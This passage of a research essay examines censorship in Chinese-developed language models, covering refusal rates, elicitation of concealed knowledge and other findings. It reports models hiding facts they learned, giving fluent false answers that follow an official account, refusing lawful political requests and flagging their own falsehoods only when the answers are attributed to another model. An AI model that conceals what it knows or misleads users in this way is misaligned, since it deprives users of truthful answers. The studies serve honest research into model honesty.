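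This simple case leaves out everything else a model learns, and the spillover in study 3 shows that real models do not keep languages completely separate. Spillover can go in either direction, so English reports might correct a Chinese falsehood, or Chinese scripts might make the English answer worse.

A user or developer can still find some disputed claims to check by asking a model the same question in several languages, but this would not show which answer is right. English text has its own errors, and agreement between languages is weak evidence that a claim is true if both accounts come from the same government. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese and English answers about China often had the same slant.

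Waight and colleagues note that companies could hide the gap by translating questions without telling users or by training models to answer consistently. If every question were translated into English, a Chinese user would get fewer errors from Chinese state text and more from English text.

In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. The answers could be checked exactly against official schedules. Every model gave the US schedule most often, between 65% and 78% of the time. Because the questions did not name a country, the US answer was not always strictly wrong, but it could mislead a parent in a country with different rules.

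When a country's schedule for a dose differed from the US one, the models were more likely to give the local answer if a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o gave the local answer about 8% of the time when 60% of the speakers lived there and 17% when 98% did. For these doses, the local government's text was correct, but foreign text usually had more influence on the answers. Forcing the models to give the same answers as in English would have removed many of the correct local ones.

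## Falsehood learned from the corpus and falsehood added in later training

A model may give a false answer because false or deleted documents kept it from learning the truth, which is the problem that noisy-label theory describes. It may also have learned the truth in pretraining, before its developers trained it to say something else, in which case the truth is still in the model but concealed.

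Suppose a model says that a strike at a state-owned mine never happened. A user would see the same answer whether the corpus contained almost nothing except official denials, or contained enough foreign reports for the model to learn about the strike and the developer then trained the model to repeat the denial.

### Chinese and American developers' models

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four models from Chinese developers with five from American ones. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases from human rights reports and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages.

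When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' answers lacked the key facts altogether, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' answers.

Some of these inaccurate answers disputed the question, some left out the important part, and others were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The Chinese government does not say this about him, so the model probably did not learn it from official text. A model trained on almost no text about Liu might produce such an answer, and so might one whose later training discouraged it from giving his real biography.

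Pan and Xu tested whether gaps in Chinese-language text could explain why refusal rates differed between developers. If so, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the language mattered less than the developer. The difference between developers also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that Chinese companies deliberately restrict particular subjects.

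This is good evidence about refusals, but weaker evidence about false answers. A model can refuse a question whether or not it knows the answer. The comparison between languages would also fail to detect filtering if a developer had filtered its English data as thoroughly as its Chinese data. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not show that regulation caused the differences.

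Chinese regulation gives companies reasons to change both their models' answers and their training data. Since 2023, companies have needed approval before releasing a model to the public, and regulators check its answers to political questions. During an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages. Training a model to avoid an answer hides information it has already learned, but removing the source of that information could prevent the next model from learning it.

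### Correct answers from censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, investigated how much censored models know. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each question five times. The researchers then selected 100 on which its accuracy was low, using 10 to develop their methods and 90 for the main test.

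To compile reference facts, the researchers collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, an American model. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, including that people commemorate the Tiananmen protests with candles and images of the Goddess of Democracy statue. Gemini 3 Flash also scored each tested answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness.

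Qwen3-32B scored 42.8 on average, compared with 94.0 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 37% of Qwen3-32B's answers contradicted at least one reference fact. But its answers varied. On questions about the Uyghurs, for example, it usually gave false answers but occasionally gave a true one.

Casademunt and colleagues tried several ways of drawing out more honest answers without giving the models information about the censored subjects. The table shows the honesty score of each model's ordinary answers and the percentage of reference facts the model stated over ten answers per question. A fact counts only if the ten answers stated it more often than they contradicted it.

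| Model | Honesty score, ordinary answers | Facts stated, ordinary answers | Facts stated, most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 41.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 39.5% | 80.5% |

All five models had learned most of the facts. A model under pressure to criticise China might guess some of them, such as that the government restricted a religion, but is unlikely to guess the name of a statue. So the corpus had not prevented the models from learning most of these facts.

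The models could also recognise many of their own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its earlier answers as if another model had written them. Qwen3-32B identified 80.9% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the true ones. With true and false answers weighted equally, its accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller Qwen3 model was 83.2% accurate, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same answers. These figures exclude answers that were hard to class as true or false.

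A model that had learned only the official account should have accepted these answers as true. Models usually accepted the implanted false facts described earlier, and often defended them when challenged. The Qwen3 models might have flagged some answers because the wording resembled propaganda, without knowing the facts. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, using statements unrelated to Chinese politics, also separated true answers from false ones with 71% and 83% accuracy.

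### Facts outside the test

These results do not show how much of the truth is missing from Chinese models, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They favored questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely over questions that it always refused. They also asked GPT-5.2 for the best-known aspects of each subject, which foreign writers have covered extensively. A protest that only local people wrote about would be unlikely to appear among the questions.

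In an extreme case, this kind of selection could hide every learned falsehood. Suppose a model knows the truth about 60 of 100 censored subjects and has learned a falsehood about the other 40. If researchers tested only subjects on which the model sometimes answered correctly, they would exclude those 40 and find concealed knowledge on every subject they tested.

The reference facts have a similar limitation. If an event was also missing from GPT-4.1-mini's training data, it could not appear on the list. If GPT-4.1-mini made an error that Gemini 3 Flash did not catch, a correct answer would lower a Chinese model's score. The percentages in the table therefore measure how much of an American model's account a Chinese model reproduces, and that account may leave out much of what happened.

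Even on these questions, with the most effective method, Qwen3-32B contradicted 8.3% of the facts and failed to mention another 5.9%. The smaller Qwen3 model contradicted 20.2% and failed to mention 6.6%. The models may never have learned these facts, or the methods may have failed to draw them out.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the finished version can help show when a falsehood entered. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the base model to match the finished model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The two models then matched on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on politically sensitive prompts about China. Using the same procedure, the researchers found no such difference between the two versions of Meta's Llama 2. These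 results suggest that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles those subjects, though they do not show what the developer intended.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed the internal signal that marks a subject as politically sensitive. After that, most of the models tested gave accurate facts, so they must have already learned them.

A smaller experiment suggests that some of the bias comes earlier. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) tested the base version of Qwen3-8B on 31 facts, comparing the probability of a true statement of each fact with those of false statements that resembled the official account. The model favoured the truth for 8 of the 9 neutrally worded facts, but for only 6 of the 22 with more critical wording.

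Sanchez concludes that the model knows the facts but suppresses them when the wording is more critical, but the neutral and critical items usually stated different facts. One neutral item said that the government used troops against protesters in 1989, while a critical one said that censors remove references to the massacre. The model may have known more about the event than about the censorship. Sanchez's Tiananmen examples compare each true statement with three false ones, so a model choosing at random would favour the truth 25% of the time. If the other items were similar, 6 out of 22, or 27%, is about what a model with no relevant knowledge would score.

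### Refusing criticism that a model recognises as criticism

A model's refusals can also differ from what it can recognise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the names of the cities and the government in each request. The models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy.

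The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. King and colleagues found a similar rule in Chinese social media censorship. But the models refused more than that rule would suggest, including 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

The researchers then asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four models did so without refusing, and they labelled this kind of criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. These models could therefore distinguish criticism from organising, but often refused to help with either. The comparison is inexact because the refusal figures come from requests in English and the classifications from requests in Chinese.

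Recognising the purpose of a request is different from knowing whether an event happened. This experiment shows that a model can make a distinction that is not visible in its behaviour, but it does not uncover concealed facts. Liu, Yu and colleagues also could not tell whether the refusals came from pretraining data, post-training or safeguards outside the model.

Some refusals come from a filter outside the model. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts about 50 uncontroversial political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the uncontroversial requests and 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% to 24%, partly because its provider blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts with a separate filter. A blocked prompt gives no information about what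 the model knows. Another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, complied with 99% and 92%, so a developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond.

### From refusal to reframing

Users can tell that a model has withheld something when it refuses to answer, but not when it gives a fluent false answer, and some models seem to be giving more of these false answers. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images. They mostly asked the models to describe politically sensitive pictures, but also asked about some of the same subjects by name.

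The researchers counted answers that advanced the Chinese government's account of a subject. One such answer described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. Across four generations of Qwen models, the share of these answers rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% in the first generation to 2.0% in the third, then rose to 4.6% in the fourth.

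A language model judged all the answers, and human experts checked a sample. The judge was usually right when it flagged an answer, but it missed more than half of those the experts flagged, so the true rates may be higher. The experts often disagreed about what counted as the government's account. The Qwen models also differed in size and design, and because they all came from one developer, the trend may not extend to other companies' models.

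The increase has two possible explanations. Alibaba may have trained newer models to replace refusals with official accounts, in which case the truth may still be in the models. Or newer models may have learned more official accounts from their corpora. The models gave the government's account 36.5% of the time when a question named the subject and 9.8% of the time when it showed only a picture. This suggests that the slant depends largely on what models have learned to say about a name, which they could have learned in either stage of training.

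### How the truth reached the models

Casademunt and colleagues' results imply that the Chinese models somehow learned the truth about many censored subjects. Foreign-language text is the most likely source, because newspapers and encyclopedias in many countries have covered them. Uncensored Chinese text from Taiwan, Hong Kong and emigrants may also have contributed. China's standards for training data allow foreign sources, and their inspection limits allow a small amount of prohibited text to remain.

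If this explanation is right, models should know more about events that became famous abroad than about those that only local people recorded. Censorship of a famous event would then have to happen mainly in later training, while a local event whose records were deleted might be missing from the model altogether. None of these studies traced a fact to its source, so this is an inference.

Another possible source is the output of American models. A developer can collect another model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) summarised a report by Anthropic that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including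 DeepSeek and Alibaba, of collecting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*).

Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports that China's embassy in Washington called similar accusations baseless in April 2026. The embassy had also said that China "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*.

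Even if the accusations are correct, distillation may have supplied few of the censored facts. The agencies mainly list capabilities in areas such as coding, reasoning, writing and customer service. The Alibaba campaign they describe took place in late 2025, months after the company released Qwen3-32B, so it cannot explain what that model knew.

Output from American models may have helped developers conceal facts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleges that DeepSeek asked Anthropic's Claude model for "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, including questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic published the allegation itself. A developer could use such material to train a model to avoid these subjects.

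A model trained on another model's answers can also pick up that model's censorship, though perhaps not all of it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that censorship in DeepSeek-R1 carried over to models trained on its output. But Casademunt and colleagues found that a version of Llama trained this way gave false answers much less often than DeepSeek-R1 itself. They suggest this may be because the original Llama was uncensored.

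### Signs of a learned falsehood

A model that has learned a falsehood and never learned the truth should give the same false answer in every language and across repeated attempts. It should also accept that answer when asked to check it, though each of these signs can mislead.

If a model answers truthfully in one language and falsely in another, it has learned the truth. The favourable slant that Waight and colleagues found in commercial models' Chinese answers is harder to interpret, because it need not involve a false statement. A model that answers falsely in every language may or may not have learned the truth. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages. Yet a later version of that model stated 92% of the reference facts when researchers used the most effective method, so its developer had apparently concealed the truth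 in more than one language.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show that it has learned the truth, but an occasional correct answer does not prove that a developer concealed it. Suppose a model has learned the exact proportions of the uniform bridge corpus and has had no later training. If 30% of the documents give the true year, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten answers will be correct. This model gives the false year more often because the false year is more common in the corpus.

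Lucky guesses are another problem. On a yes-or-no question, a model that answers at random is almost certain to be right at least once in ten attempts. With 50 equally likely answers, the chance is about 18%. Researchers should therefore ask for names, places or dates, and count how often the correct answer appears.

Asking a model to check its own answers can distinguish concealed knowledge from the bridge case, since a model that favours 1934 should accept 1934 as correct. But the result depends on how researchers ask. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3 model directly whether its last answer contained errors, it was 34% accurate, worse than guessing. It was 83% accurate when they attributed the same answers to another model. If the researchers had asked only the direct question, they might have concluded that the model did not know the truth.

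A falsehood that passed all these tests, and that no method of drawing out honest answers could shift, was probably learned from the corpus. A few specific correct answers can show that a model has learned a fact, but no number of false answers can prove that it hasn't. Searching the training corpus would be more conclusive, but Alibaba and DeepSeek do not publish theirs. Researchers could instead test facts from evidence that never reached the public web, such as sealed records or unpublished interviews, to see how a model answers when its corpus almost certainly lacked the truth.
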